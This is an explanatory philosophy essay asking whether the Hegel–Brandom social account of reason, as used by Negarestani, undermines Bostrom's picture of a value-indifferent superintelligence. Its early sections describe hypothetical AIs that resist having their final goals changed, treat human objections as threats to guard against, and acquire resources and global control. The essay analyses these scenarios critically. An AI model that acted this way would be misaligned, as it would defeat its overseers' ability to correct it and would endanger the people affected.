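# The social account of reason and whether it rules out value-indifferent artificial successors

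## What AI-risk arguments assume about a superintelligent mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a mind that can reason could exist alone, and about whether it could be unresponsive to reasons about its own goals. The social account of reason holds that a being can think and act for reasons only as a member of a community whose members hold one another to norms, meaning standards of what one ought to say, infer and do. This tradition runs from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) to the contemporary American philosopher Robert Brandom.

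Unlike the social account, a well-known family of arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence starts with a single machine that becomes far more intelligent than any human being (a superintelligence) and pursues a goal that nobody persuaded it to adopt and nobody could persuade it to abandon. *Intelligence and Spirit*, published in 2018 by the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, uses the social account to build a model of artificial general intelligence (a machine with at least the general mental abilities of a human). If that account is true, such a lone machine with a fixed goal may be less plausible than it first appears, but whether this follows depends a good deal on what the risk arguments assume.

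### Intelligence as skill in reaching goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) summarises the story behind the arguments. A machine with intelligence like ours would soon design a smarter version of itself, which would design a smarter one still, and so on until one exceeded human abilities by as much as ours exceed a mouse's. Petersen takes the story from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had set out its assumptions about minds and goals in an earlier paper.

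In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The definition does not specify the ends. A program that looks for the quickest way to lose a game of chess needs the same skill at foreseeing consequences as one that looks for the quickest way to win.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and goals are two axes at right angles, each point on the graph represents a possible agent, and either coordinate can change without the other.

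Bostrom's examples are deliberately silly. He writes that one can conceive of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, meaning every part of the universe it could ever affect. The paperclip maximiser has since become the stock example in the field. Bostrom adds that such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

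The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complicated goals. Goals may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making before they count as its own, which takes processing power. An agent that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only logical possibility, and Bostrom denies in a footnote that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one liked. The thesis does not imply that artificial minds will in fact have bizarre goals, since a machine that copied a human brain in detail might inherit that person's motives. But if the thesis is true, we cannot take comfort in the thought that any sufficiently intelligent system would develop decent values by itself.

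Bostrom finds some support for the thesis in David Hume, who held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is good and remain unmoved. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do move whoever holds them, because a strong enough standing desire could override those beliefs, or a highly intelligent machine might never come to hold them. The machine's constitution might also be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponded to beliefs and desires, and for that case Bostrom offers the more neutral term "optimization process". This is a large concession, though Bostrom does not present it as one. The machine in the risk arguments need not be a thinker in the ordinary sense, so a theory of what thinkers must be like may not apply to it.

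Bostrom comments only briefly on social life. He says we might expect an extraterrestrial, as a product of evolution, to have motives to do with food, injury or the protection of offspring. A member of an intelligent social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and perhaps worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". Bostrom treats society here as a source of likes and dislikes, which a mind with another origin could lack and be no worse at thinking. Hegel and Brandom claim that a creature needs others in order to think at all, whatever it likes or dislikes. Bostrom does not argue for or against that claim here.

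### Why an agent would guard its goals

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent will usually have a reason to keep its final goals, a tendency he calls goal-content integrity. This tendency would make a bizarre goal more alarming, because the agent would be less willing to reconsider it.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and someone proposes to alter it so that it wants staples instead. The agent judges the proposal by its present goal, and it expects fewer paperclips if it is altered, so it has a reason to resist. The same reasoning applies to any other final goal, because a future self that keeps the goal will usually achieve at least as much of it as one that pursues something else. It does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will drop as soon as it finds a better route to the same end.

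"Usually" is not "always", and Bostrom lists several circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

- Other agents may be able to read its goals. An agent that potential partners do not trust misses out on good deals, so it might adopt the keeping of its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so.
- Others may have preferences about what its goals should be, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
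- It may already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent whom compassion moves.
- Some part of a goal may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

The presence of other agents makes some difference in Bostrom's account, since the cases about trust and about others' preferences depend on it. In every case he lists, though, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goals. No agent in these cases gives up its goal because someone has shown it that the goal is not worth having.

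Human beings seem to be counterexamples, and Bostrom discusses one case. A person decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not like children now. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already place a final value on caring about someone in that way, or on the experiences and social role of a parent, so the new value comes from the old ones. That may explain many parents' decisions, but it is less clear whether it explains every case in which people change their minds about what matters, and Bostrom allows that many factors may be involved.

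Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of final goals to protect those goals and to seek survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and the danger comes from combining it with orthogonality. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi can use any amount of computing hardware, and human beings are both a possible threat to its plans and a source of physical material. A modest goal offers only limited protection, because an agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count as long as it had no better use for them.

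### Singletons and solitary minds

AI-risk arguments often assume a machine with no rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word "singleton" for any world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the top, though the word is easily misread as meaning a mind on its own. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

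All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding arms races, but a singleton need not be a machine or a single mind. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. It might not even have a conventional government. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they would together count as a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one. In the 2012 paper, he considers the narrower case of a "superintelligent singleton", a superintelligent agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore decide global policy unilaterally.

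A solitary mind neither recognises nor is recognised by any other mind. Recognition is a technical term from Hegel. To recognise someone is to treat them as able to bind themselves to norms and to hold others to them. Two people recognise each other if they take each other's promises seriously and each accepts the other's right to complain about a broken one.

An argument that no solitary mind can reason is not yet an argument against singletons, because a singleton need not be a solitary mind. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but its citizens would give one another reasons every day. A mind that came into being on a barren planet, with no company and no tools, would be solitary but would rule nothing. A superintelligent machine in control of the Earth might or might not be solitary, depending on whether it treated its human subjects as people to whom it owed an answer or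 only as part of the environment.

### Three senses of "value-indifferent"

The term "value-indifferent" has at least three senses when applied to the machine that people fear, and the differences between them matter.

A machine may be value-indifferent in the sense that it does not care about human values, even if it cares a great deal about other values. For example, a society of artificial minds could have courts, customs and a demanding morality of its own that gives no weight to human welfare.

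The phrase may instead mean that a machine's final goal is arbitrary, in that its intelligence played no part in selecting it. The sand-counter of Boracay is an example. Its makers could have given it another goal, and it would have pursued that equally well.

The phrase can also describe a machine that is closed to reasons about its goals. For example, a medical machine might work devotedly to lengthen lives because its programmers defined health as length of life. A patient objects that forty more years of agony are not health. The machine understands the objection well enough to predict what the patient will do next, but treats it only as a sign that someone may try to change the machine's goal, and takes precautions.

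The paperclip maximiser, as people usually describe it, is value-indifferent in all these ways at once, which makes them easy to confuse. An argument may rule out one kind of value-indifference but not another. For example, a proof that every reasoner must be open to reasons about its goals would show that the medical machine is not a reasoner. It would not rule out the society of artificial minds, whose members might consider every human plea and still reject it.

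Sentience is the capacity to sense or feel, which a creature may have without any concepts. Sapience is the capacity to use concepts, to judge and to act for reasons. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, describes the difference as one between acknowledging a law and merely being subject to it, and counts the alarm calls of social animals as sentience. Bostrom's definition of intelligence mentions neither capacity. It allows for a system that plans superbly and feels nothing, but leaves open whether a system could plan superbly without concepts.

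### Negarestani's route to the question

Negarestani grew up in Shiraz during the Iran–Iraq war and trained as a systems engineer. His first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), mixes horror fiction, theology and Middle Eastern geopolitics. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) describes the book as influenced by Nick Land, an English philosopher who expected capitalism and its technology to produce an artificial superintelligence wholly beyond human comprehension. According to Le, Negarestani expected much the same at the time. Negarestani did not belong to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group around Land at the University of Warwick, though people now tend to describe him as a member, as the blog post *Cyberfeminist Beginnings, Cyberfeminist Ends* complains.

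Over the following decade Negarestani turned against this outlook. His later work draws on Hegel, Brandom and Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American philosopher who held that knowing something means being able to justify what one says. The 2014 essay already identifies "giving and asking for reasons", the practice in which speakers make claims, challenge them and defend them, as what is distinctive about human beings. Its sequel, *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, adds that rational agency is "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological". This implies that a machine could have rational agency, though apparently not on its own. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, a 2018 interview with Fabio Gironi, Negarestani called Land a great writer of English but a conservative thinker whose ideas about cybernetics had not advanced since the 1970s.

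Negarestani's politics are close to left accelerationism. Accelerationists want to push capitalism's technological and economic processes further instead of resisting them, and those on the left hope this will lead beyond capitalism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the label as a criticism in 2010, and Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the idea in a 2013 manifesto, as *A Marxist heresy?* recounts. Negarestani told Gironi that he wholeheartedly supported what Srnicek and Williams were trying to do. He also complained that left accelerationism had no plan for education, which he regards as the collective cultivation of minds.

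*Intelligence and Spirit* uses "spirit" in the sense of Hegel's *Geist*, the norm-governed life that thinking beings share. Urbanomic, the book's publisher, describes *Geist* as "a multi-agent conception of mind". In Negarestani and Mackay's *Reengineering Philosophy*, a published conversation from the book's launch, Negarestani refused to equate intelligence with problem-solving and other "intelligent behaviours", which he thinks are common in nature and can be captured by algorithms. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something much closer to those behaviours, so part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

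*The Child is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan, 2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's *Intelligence & Spirit*, cites Bostrom's definition of intelligence and argues that any such view leads inevitably to fears about maximisers. This may well explain where the fears come from, but they could still be justified if someone can build what the definition describes. The book gives limited help here. It criticises a good deal of futurist writing but does not engage with arguments about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), as a reader's overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, observes.

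People who tell stories about superintelligence describe a machine that acts on its own account, weighs values, organises its pursuit of goals and improves itself. When it has to deal with others, it negotiates, threatens and plots. In a passage from the book that Le quotes, Negarestani objects that all of this presupposes self-knowledge, which no machine has merely because it is powerful. He thinks a mind comes to know itself among others, by learning a common language in which they can contradict it. A mind that has learned to ask for reasons in this way can also ask for reasons for its goals. If the machine in the story really uses concepts, reasons about what to do and governs itself, then its ideals, whatever they are, must be open to correction. If it does none of these things, the storyteller still has to explain what makes it intelligent.

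## How mutual recognition is said to create norms

Negarestani takes from Brandom the idea that a mind can give and ask for reasons only among other minds. Brandom defends this idea mainly in *Making It Explicit* (1994), a theory of language, and *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a reading of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Brandom starts from the claim, which he traces to Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), that to reason is to bind oneself to norms. Hegel made other people part of the account because he found a difficulty in Kant's explanation of how a person binds themselves.

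### Judging as taking responsibility

Iron rusts in damp air but not in dry air. In a thin sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds, as Brandom notes in the lecture *The Structure of Desire and Recognition*, but nobody thinks that a rusty gate has judged the air to be damp. Kant, as Brandom reads him, explains the difference by commitment rather than by experience. Unlike the gate, a person who judges that the air is damp has taken on a commitment. She may be right or wrong, and others may ask her why she thinks so.

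Brandom (1999), in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, says that one of Kant's most basic ideas is that we are responsible for our judgements and actions in a way that merely natural creatures are not responsible for their responses. On this view, concepts are the rules that determine whether we have judged or acted correctly. Kant therefore asked how concepts bind us, whereas Descartes had asked how clearly we grasp them.

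Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, a draft chapter of *A Spirit of Trust*, breaks this responsibility into three tasks. Someone who judges that a coin is copper ought to accept what follows, such as that it conducts electricity. She ought to have reasons for the judgement, and she ought to drop any other commitment that conflicts with it. Doing this keeps her judgements together as one point of view, and for Kant that unity makes her a self. The word "copper" on its own commits nobody to anything. The smallest thing a person can be responsible for is a whole judgement, so Kant explained concepts by the part they play in judgements, whereas earlier logicians had built judgements out of concepts.

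If this is right, sapience is a standing that a creature has rather than something inside it. The question is then how anyone acquires that standing.

On an older view, obligations come from the commands of a superior, and ultimately from God. Brandom's chapter traces the decline of this view among early modern philosophers. Thomas Hobbes based God's right to command on irresistible power. Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, objected in 1672 that strength alone puts nobody under an obligation, and that a subordinate must also have received some great benefit or have consented. G. W. Leibniz then argued that the account was circular. If a superior needs a right to command, and every right comes from a superior's command, nobody could ever have acquired the right in the first place. Jean-Jacques Rousseau kept command and obedience but gave both roles to the same person, and wrote that obedience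 to a law one has prescribed for oneself is freedom.

Kant turned Rousseau's remark into a test for any obligation. A rule binds me only if I acknowledge it as binding. Brandom calls this the autonomy thesis. A robber, for example, can force me to hand over my wallet, but that does not oblige me to do so.

He restates it in terms of normative statuses and normative attitudes. A normative status is a standing such as being committed, entitled, responsible or authoritative. A normative attitude is attributing such a standing to someone else or acknowledging one's own. For Kant, one attitude is enough to create a status, because I make myself responsible by taking myself to be responsible. On his view, every rational being has the authority to do this, and other rational beings have a duty to respect that authority, which does not come from anyone's attitudes.

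### The trouble with binding oneself

Suppose a man resolves to eat no meat and is the only judge of what the resolution requires. On Monday he eats chicken and decides that chicken is not meat. On Tuesday he decides the same about ham. Whatever he does will count as keeping his resolution, so it is hard to see what he resolved to do. Brandom makes this point by borrowing Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that where whatever seems right to me is right, we cannot talk about "right" at all.

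Brandom argues that authority over whether a rule binds someone must be separate from authority over what the rule demands. The man has the first kind, since he could have made no resolution and gone on eating meat. If he also had the second, he would not have bound himself to anything.

The meaning of the word "meat" would settle the matter, whatever the man thinks, if concepts came with a definite content that fixed for every case whether they apply. Kant seems to have supposed that they do. According to Brandom, Hegel thought that Kant had assumed such concepts without explaining how anyone acquires one, or acquires one rather than another that differs from it only slightly. (Saul Kripke later found a related sceptical problem about rules in Wittgenstein.) The difficulty is worse for Brandom than for most philosophers, because he also thinks that words get their meaning from the way people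 use them. If the man's own use alone fixed what he meant by "meat", his eating ham would help to fix it too.

### A division of labour

On Brandom's reading, Hegel solves the problem by giving the two kinds of authority to different people. As Brandom puts it, "I commit myself, but then they hold me to it."

A speaker is free to say "That metal is molybdenum" or "I promise to drive you to the airport tomorrow morning", and nobody else can make the promise for her. But once she has made it, she cannot decide that a lift to the nearest bus stop fulfils it, or that two in the afternoon counts as morning. Brandom compares this to a game in which the other players are also the referees, and to the separation of legislature and judiciary.

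The people who hold a speaker to her word may know much more than she does about what it implies. If I say that a coin is copper, I am committed to its melting at about 1085 °C, even if I don't know that copper melts at that temperature. Houlgate explains in a review of *A Spirit of Trust* that the speaker decides whether to call the coin copper, while metallurgists, whose authority she recognises, administer what the claim implies.

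This could just move the difficulty from the individual to the group. If whatever seems right to the metallurgists is right, they are in the same position as the man with the ham. Brandom denies that the other players dictate what a claim means. In the 1999 article he describes a negotiation in which the speaker and those who assess her each have some authority and neither has the last word. Brandom's *Recollection and Recognition* (2019), a set of lectures, adds that a person who calls a coin copper answers to the real content of the concept, not merely to what she or anyone else believes about copper.

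Brandom uses history to explain how there can be a real content that nobody yet fully grasps. People keep finding that their commitments conflict. For example, someone who believes that whales are fish and that fish breathe water will eventually see a whale come up for air. She then has to give up one of her beliefs, and her successors will look back and say that whales were never fish and that the evidence gradually revealed this. Brandom calls this way of looking back "recollection". It lets a community treat its present norms as something it discovered, even though it also made them.

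This account makes sense of the idea that a whole community might be wrong, since a later community can judge that it was. It is less clear that the account provides a standard beyond what some later community accepts. Houlgate notes that recollection, as Brandom describes it, gives no direct access to the truth and explains only how we come to regard ourselves as knowing something objective. Other people may also not be the only possible source of the distance that a commitment needs. A person's later self, or a world that resists their expectations, might provide it too.

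### Keeping score

To hold one another to their commitments, people have to keep track of them. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, and it is central to *Making It Explicit*. Each participant in a conversation keeps track of what every speaker is committed to and entitled to. Speakers have to answer for the claims they are committed to, and they are entitled to a claim when they have the right to make it, for instance because they have good reasons or are well placed to tell.

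A speaker can have commitments that she does not acknowledge and commitments to which she is not entitled. *Précis of A Spirit of Trust* (Brandom, 2020) illustrates both with examples from zoology. A person who says that a creature is a reptile is committed to its being a vertebrate, even if she denies that it is one. A muddled person may also say that a single creature is both a reptile and a rodent. She can hold both beliefs, but she cannot be entitled to both, because no animal could be both a reptile and a rodent.

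An exchange between two people sorting tins of paint shows how the tally changes. Each lid is marked with a dab of the paint in the tin. Ada looks at a lid and says, "It is red." Ben now treats her as committed to the claims that the paint is red and that it is coloured, though she said only the first. Her claim also rules out the paint being green. Because she is looking straight at the lid in good light, Ben takes her to be entitled to her claim, so he could tell a customer that the paint is red and refer any doubts to her.

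Then Ben remembers that Ada often confuses red with green, and he says so. She has not taken her claim back, so she is still committed to it, but she needs a better reason than the look of the lid. Her entitlement to "It is coloured" survives, because the paint is coloured whether it is red or green. Ada turns the tin round, finds the word "green" on the label and says, "It is green." She has made two claims that exclude each other, and Ben treats her as entitled to neither until she chooses between them. She withdraws the first, and the label entitles her to the second.

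Ben's score for Ada runs as follows.

| What has just happened | Ada is committed to | Ada is entitled to | Her claims exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada says "It is red" | red, coloured | red, coloured | green |
| Ben mentions that she confuses red and green | red, coloured | coloured | green |
| Ada reads the label and says "It is green" | red, green, coloured | coloured | each other |
| Ada takes back "It is red" | green, coloured | green, coloured | red |

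Ada keeps score too, and her score may differ from Ben's. If she had said "crimson" without knowing that crimson is a shade of red, her own score would have shown no commitment to red, while Ben's would have correctly shown one. If Ben believed that maroon was a kind of green, Ada could correct him. Each score is an attitude, while Ada's actual commitment is a status that both of them are trying to get right. Brandom thinks that without a second scorekeeper, nothing would distinguish the status from the attitude.

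The table also illustrates Brandom's account of meaning, in which the word "red" means what it does because of what entitles people to use it, what follows from it and what it excludes. A sensor that flashed the word whenever light of the right wavelength reached it would be much like the rusty gate. The sensor might be more reliable than Ada, but nothing it did would count as drawing a consequence or withdrawing a claim.

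Brandom's two books differ on how much the speaker herself contributes to being responsible. In a footnote to the 2019 lectures, Brandom says that *Making It Explicit* treats responsibility as a matter of doing something that entitles others to hold one responsible. Enlistment in the British forces used to work this way. A man who accepted a coin, the King's or Queen's shilling, had enlisted whether or not he understood what he was doing. Brandom describes the book's approach as a deliberate experiment to see how far the boldest hypothesis would go. In his reading of Hegel, a person is fully responsible only if she acknowledges the responsibility and somebody else attributes it to her.

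### A standing that others must confer

Ben can hold Ada to her word only if she grants him the authority to do so. By granting it, she recognises him in Hegel's sense.

Brandom explains the structure of recognition with the example of being a good chess player. I decide whom I count as a good player, whether that is anyone who can play a legal game or only grandmasters. I don't have the same control over whether those people count me as a good player. They probably will if my standard is low, but if I admire only grandmasters, I may wait a long time for their recognition. By choosing whom to recognise, I choose the standard that applies to me and give those people the authority to say whether I meet it.

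Brandom thinks being a self, someone who can take on commitments at all, is a general status that works like the specific status of being a good chess player. To be a self is to be recognised by the people one recognises. I can recognise others, but whether they recognise me depends on them. When they do, their recognition makes us a community and makes each of us a self at the same time.

The chess example is persuasive partly because "good" is a word of praise. A player on a desert island might still be strong even if no grandmaster had heard of her, and she could show it by beating any visitor. Brandom needs standing as a thinker to be more like club membership, which people confer, than like strength at chess, which they discover.

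The account also has a circularity problem similar to the one Leibniz noticed. My recognition of you helps to make you a self only if I have the authority to recognise you, and I have that authority only if you, with the same authority, recognise me. Kant avoided the problem by holding that every rational being has this authority from the start. Brandom replies that neither person needs to have it first. Neither person's attitude is enough alone, but when the two attitudes match, both people acquire the authority together. Agreements work this way, since neither party is bound until both have accepted. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most agreements rely on an existing practice of making agreements.

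A child does not face this difficulty, because it can join a community that already has a language. To explain how the first community could have arisen, Brandom tells a story about animals. A hungry animal treats something as food by eating it, and it has made a mistake if the thing does not relieve its hunger. A second animal sees that the first has eaten a fruit and stopped looking for food, and becomes disposed to eat that kind of fruit when hungry. The second animal does not feel the first one's hunger, but it lets the first one's success count in favour of its own future behaviour. Brandom sees this as a primitive way of acknowledging authority. A sceptic could describe the same episode as learning by imitation, with no norms involved. Brandom calls the result only a "proto-conception" of selves, so the story may show how recognition could have grown out of desire without showing exactly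 where norms begin.

It is also unclear how many people mutual recognition requires. In the 2015 chapter, Brandom says that recognition is basically a relation between an "I" and a "thou", and that larger communities grow by linking such pairs. In a set of course notes, he writes that the attitudes that really institute statuses belong to an entire community. Two people who recognised only each other might meet the requirement, but they would be a poor substitute for the metallurgists.

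### The master and the servant

Hegel argues for mutual recognition partly by describing what happens when it fails. In a passage of the *Phenomenology*, two people fight, each risking death to win the other's recognition. One gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant. The master is now recognised by someone he does not have to recognise in return.

Brandom treats the master as an allegory of the mistaken idea that someone could have authority without responsibility. The master wants his word alone to make things so. Suppose he announces a feast for noon and it begins at three. If nobody may hold him to what he said, three o'clock will count as noon whenever he likes. He is in the same position as the man who resolved to eat no meat. Committing oneself to something definite means letting a standard apply to what one does next, and the master accepts no such standard. He also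 cannot ask whether he really has the authority he claims, because that would mean admitting he could be wrong. Brandom concludes that the master cannot commit himself to any definite content. Brandom even regards Kant's self-governing individual as a late and enlightened version of the master, since there too one person's attitude is supposed to be enough.

The recognition the master receives is also of little use to him. Applause from people whose judgement a chess player dismisses does not convince him that he is a good player.

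On this reading, Hegel argues that the master misunderstands himself, but the master can do so for a long time while keeping his power and being served by others. A further argument would be needed to show that a powerful machine in his position would fail at anything it was trying to do. Real slave-owners were also seldom masters in this pure sense, since they made contracts with other slave-owners, who could take them to court. The allegory is an objection to answering to nobody, but it does not show that a person who answers to some people must answer to everyone.

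Houlgate considers the fear of death essential to the servant's freedom, and finds it remarkable that Brandom leaves it out of his discussion of this passage. The omission matters a little for the social thesis because, if Houlgate is right, the servant gains something important from an experience that does not consist in being recognised by anyone.

### From recognising others to recognising oneself

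Brandom claims that self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as a self, depends on mutual recognition. In *The Structure of Desire and Recognition* he supports this with a short logical argument.

Here xRy means "x recognises y". If recognition is symmetric, xRy implies yRx. If it is also transitive, xRy and yRz together imply xRz. Under both assumptions, if x recognises some y, then y also recognises x by symmetry. Transitivity, with x in the place of z, then gives xRx, which means that x recognises x.

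The proof is valid, but it needs x to recognise someone. Brandom mentions this condition in a footnote and thinks he can leave it out. It matters for solitary minds, because a hermit who recognises nobody satisfies both rules trivially. There are no pairs to break them, so nothing follows about whether the hermit recognises himself.

The proof also shows only that mutual recognition is enough for self-recognition, provided that recognition is transitive. Brandom had asked why mutual recognition is necessary for it, and the proof does not explain that. A single being that recognised only itself would satisfy both symmetry and transitivity.

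To rule out such a being, Brandom has to rely on his account of where the idea of a self comes from. An animal's own hunger simply drives it to eat. It does not feel another animal's hunger, but it can treat that hunger as a standard by which the other's eating succeeds or fails. He infers that creatures can at first treat only others' attitudes as having authority, and can treat their own that way only later. This claim about the order in which the ability becomes available may well be true of animals like us, but the algebra does not make it any more certain.

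It is also doubtful whether recognition is transitive. Brandom agrees that its simplest form is not. I may treat a bird as an authority on berries although the bird does not recognise anybody. He therefore defines a "robust" form, in which I recognise someone as a recogniser. He says this means accepting the authority of her recognitions over mine, so that I must recognise whomever she recognises. He adds that he is leaving out some subtleties.

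The definition seems too demanding. Suppose a friend believes her parrot makes promises. I can believe she is fully able to bind herself and to hold me to my word, and still think she is wrong about the parrot. Brandom might answer that only her successful recognitions count. But then something other than her attitude has to determine whether the parrot deserves recognition, even though recognition was supposed to create the status. His own chess example also supports this objection. If I admire only grandmasters, and one of them generously calls every beginner a good player, I do not have to agree.

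In the 2015 chapter, Brandom puts the transitivity principle more cautiously: if I recognise someone, I am committed to recognising everyone they recognise. This allows for people often failing to do so, but it shows only that I ought to recognise myself, not that I do. A more modest version of the argument may still work. If I take you to be a good judge of who can undertake commitments, and you treat me as someone who can, I have a reason to see myself that way. This does not require recognition to be transitive in general.

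Russon (2020) points out in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust* that actual communities of mutual recognition always leave some agents out. Brandom accepts this in the 2020 *Précis* and distinguishes what people do from what they are committed to doing. He says that recognition is always particular and contingent, but that anyone who uses concepts at all has implicitly committed themselves to treating every other concept user as a member. He expects people to see this commitment only once they have reached a form of self-understanding that does not yet exist.

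### Norms that may not wait for recognition

Russon accepts Brandom's argument that recognition contains a demand for reciprocity, but objects that freedom involves more than reciprocal recognition. His example is the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, a slave whom those around him did not treat as an equal, but who knew that his standing did not depend on how they saw him. Russon thinks the authority of mathematics and morality does not depend on other people either. When we see that two things equal to a third must equal each other, we see something that holds beyond any experience we could have, and we are aware that it binds us whether or not anyone else agrees.

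The case of Epictetus shows at most that a person can keep the standing of a reasoner when those in power refuse to recognize it. It does not show that he could have acquired that standing alone, since he learned his language and his philosophy from other people. The mathematical example is harder for Brandom to answer. He can say that we learned the word "equal" from others, but Russon's point is about what makes the claim binding, which may have nothing to do with how we learned it. Brandom replies briefly that Russon is looking for a notion of the unconditioned that plays no role in his reading of Hegel.

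Houlgate makes a similar complaint on scholarly grounds. He admires the coherence of *A Spirit of Trust* but thinks its ideas are mostly Brandom's own. If he is right, that would not make them false. Brandom openly says that "authority" and "responsibility" are his own terms for what Hegel calls independence and dependence. The disagreement matters here because Houlgate and Brandom attribute to Hegel different views of how far norms are social.

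On that reading, Hegel might well agree that human practices institute empirical concepts such as "copper". He would not say the same about right, the basic concept of his legal and political philosophy, or about the concepts of logic. Right follows from what a free will must will in order to be free, so people ought to recognize it even before anyone does. Courts and laws make it actual but do not create it. He takes the concepts of logic to belong to thought and to being itself, and he thinks a philosopher can derive them without consulting anyone's practices.

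Houlgate also doubts that people in a healthy society spend much time holding one another responsible. He argues that, for Hegel, ethical life is largely habit. A good citizen or parent does what the situation calls for because upbringing has made it second nature. This is still a social account of norms, but it gives more weight to how a community forms its members than to the exchange of challenges and answers that Brandom describes.

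Brandom needs the stronger claim that every norm requires someone to administer it in order to conclude that reasoning is impossible without others. On Houlgate's more limited view, what a thinker means by "copper" could depend on metallurgists without the rule that she should not contradict herself depending on anyone else.

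## Whether a solitary mind could reason

People who call reason social may mean any of three things, and only one of them rules out a solitary reasoner.

People who say that reason is social may be making one of three claims. The developmental claim is that nobody learns to reason alone. This is plausible for human children, who get their first words from other people, but it concerns how we acquire the skill, and a mind built with the skill would be an exception. The maintenance claim is that a reasoner needs company to keep reasoning well, because a hermit whom nobody contradicts will become confused. This could be true of us and false of a creature with a better memory. The constitutive claim is that nothing a creature does counts as reasoning unless there are others to hold it to norms, much as nobody can be married alone.

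Brandom needs the constitutive claim because, on his account, a commitment requires both a person who acknowledges it and another who attributes it. If only the developmental claim were true, a solitary reasoner would be unlikely, but the nature of reasons would not rule one out.

### Plus and quus

The best-known argument for the constitutive claim comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke found the argument in Wittgenstein and did not clearly endorse it, so philosophers usually credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

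Suppose you have done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Every sum you have ever done fits addition and "quus" equally well, because quus is defined to match addition on all those sums and differ on some others. The sceptic asks what fact about you, up to yesterday, made it true that you meant plus rather than quus. He is not questioning arithmetic itself.

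You can't answer the sceptic by pointing to an explanation you once gave yourself, such as that the sum of two positive numbers is always larger than either, with no exceptions. That explanation was in words, and the sceptic can give "exception" a nonstandard meaning too. Saying that you feel yourself following the rule doesn't help either. As Blackburn (1984) remarks in *The Individual Strikes Back*, a lunatic who covers pages with symbols and thinks he is doing sums might say the same.

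A more promising answer is that you were disposed to say 125, had anyone asked. Kripke objects that your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too big for you to add, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. Blackburn thinks both objections are weaker than they look. A disposition can cover cases that never come up. For example, a glass is brittle even though it would decay before anyone could smash it on Alpha Centauri. And a person who adds badly is usually also disposed to take the answer back when she checks it, which is some evidence of what she was trying to do. But he agrees with Kripke that facts about your dispositions are facts about what you would say, and that the sceptic asked what you ought to say to be faithful to what you meant.

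Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that there is no such fact about you, and instead explains when people may say that someone means plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example that we may judge that a woman means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. A teacher whose pupil answers 5 will not yet say that the pupil can add. If we consider the pupil on her own, nobody else judges her answers, and whatever answer she feels inclined to give will seem right to her.

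### Whether a community does any better

Blackburn replies that the sceptic has "suddenly gone very soft" if he does not challenge the community too. No community has added every pair of numbers either, so its past practice also fits any number of bent rules. Its members might even be following different bent rules and have agreed so far by luck. Blackburn calls such a group "thoroughly Goodmanned", after Nelson Goodman, who invented the predicate "grue" to raise a similar problem about prediction. If the lone adder cannot prove that he means plus, the community cannot prove that its members follow the same rule.

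The community would have an answer if agreement were the standard of correctness, but it is not the standard for addition. If everyone else began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, I would still be right to say 125. Agreement is the standard in the orchestra without scores that Blackburn imagines, where any tune is as good as another but a player can still be wrong by hitting a note that clashes with everyone else's chord.

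Kripke's defender can fall back on the claim that the community credits its members with following rules, and that no further fact lies behind its doing so. Blackburn answers that a lone person can credit himself in the same way. He compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. If I may treat my neighbour as meaning what I mean because our answers have matched well enough so far, I may treat my past self the same way.

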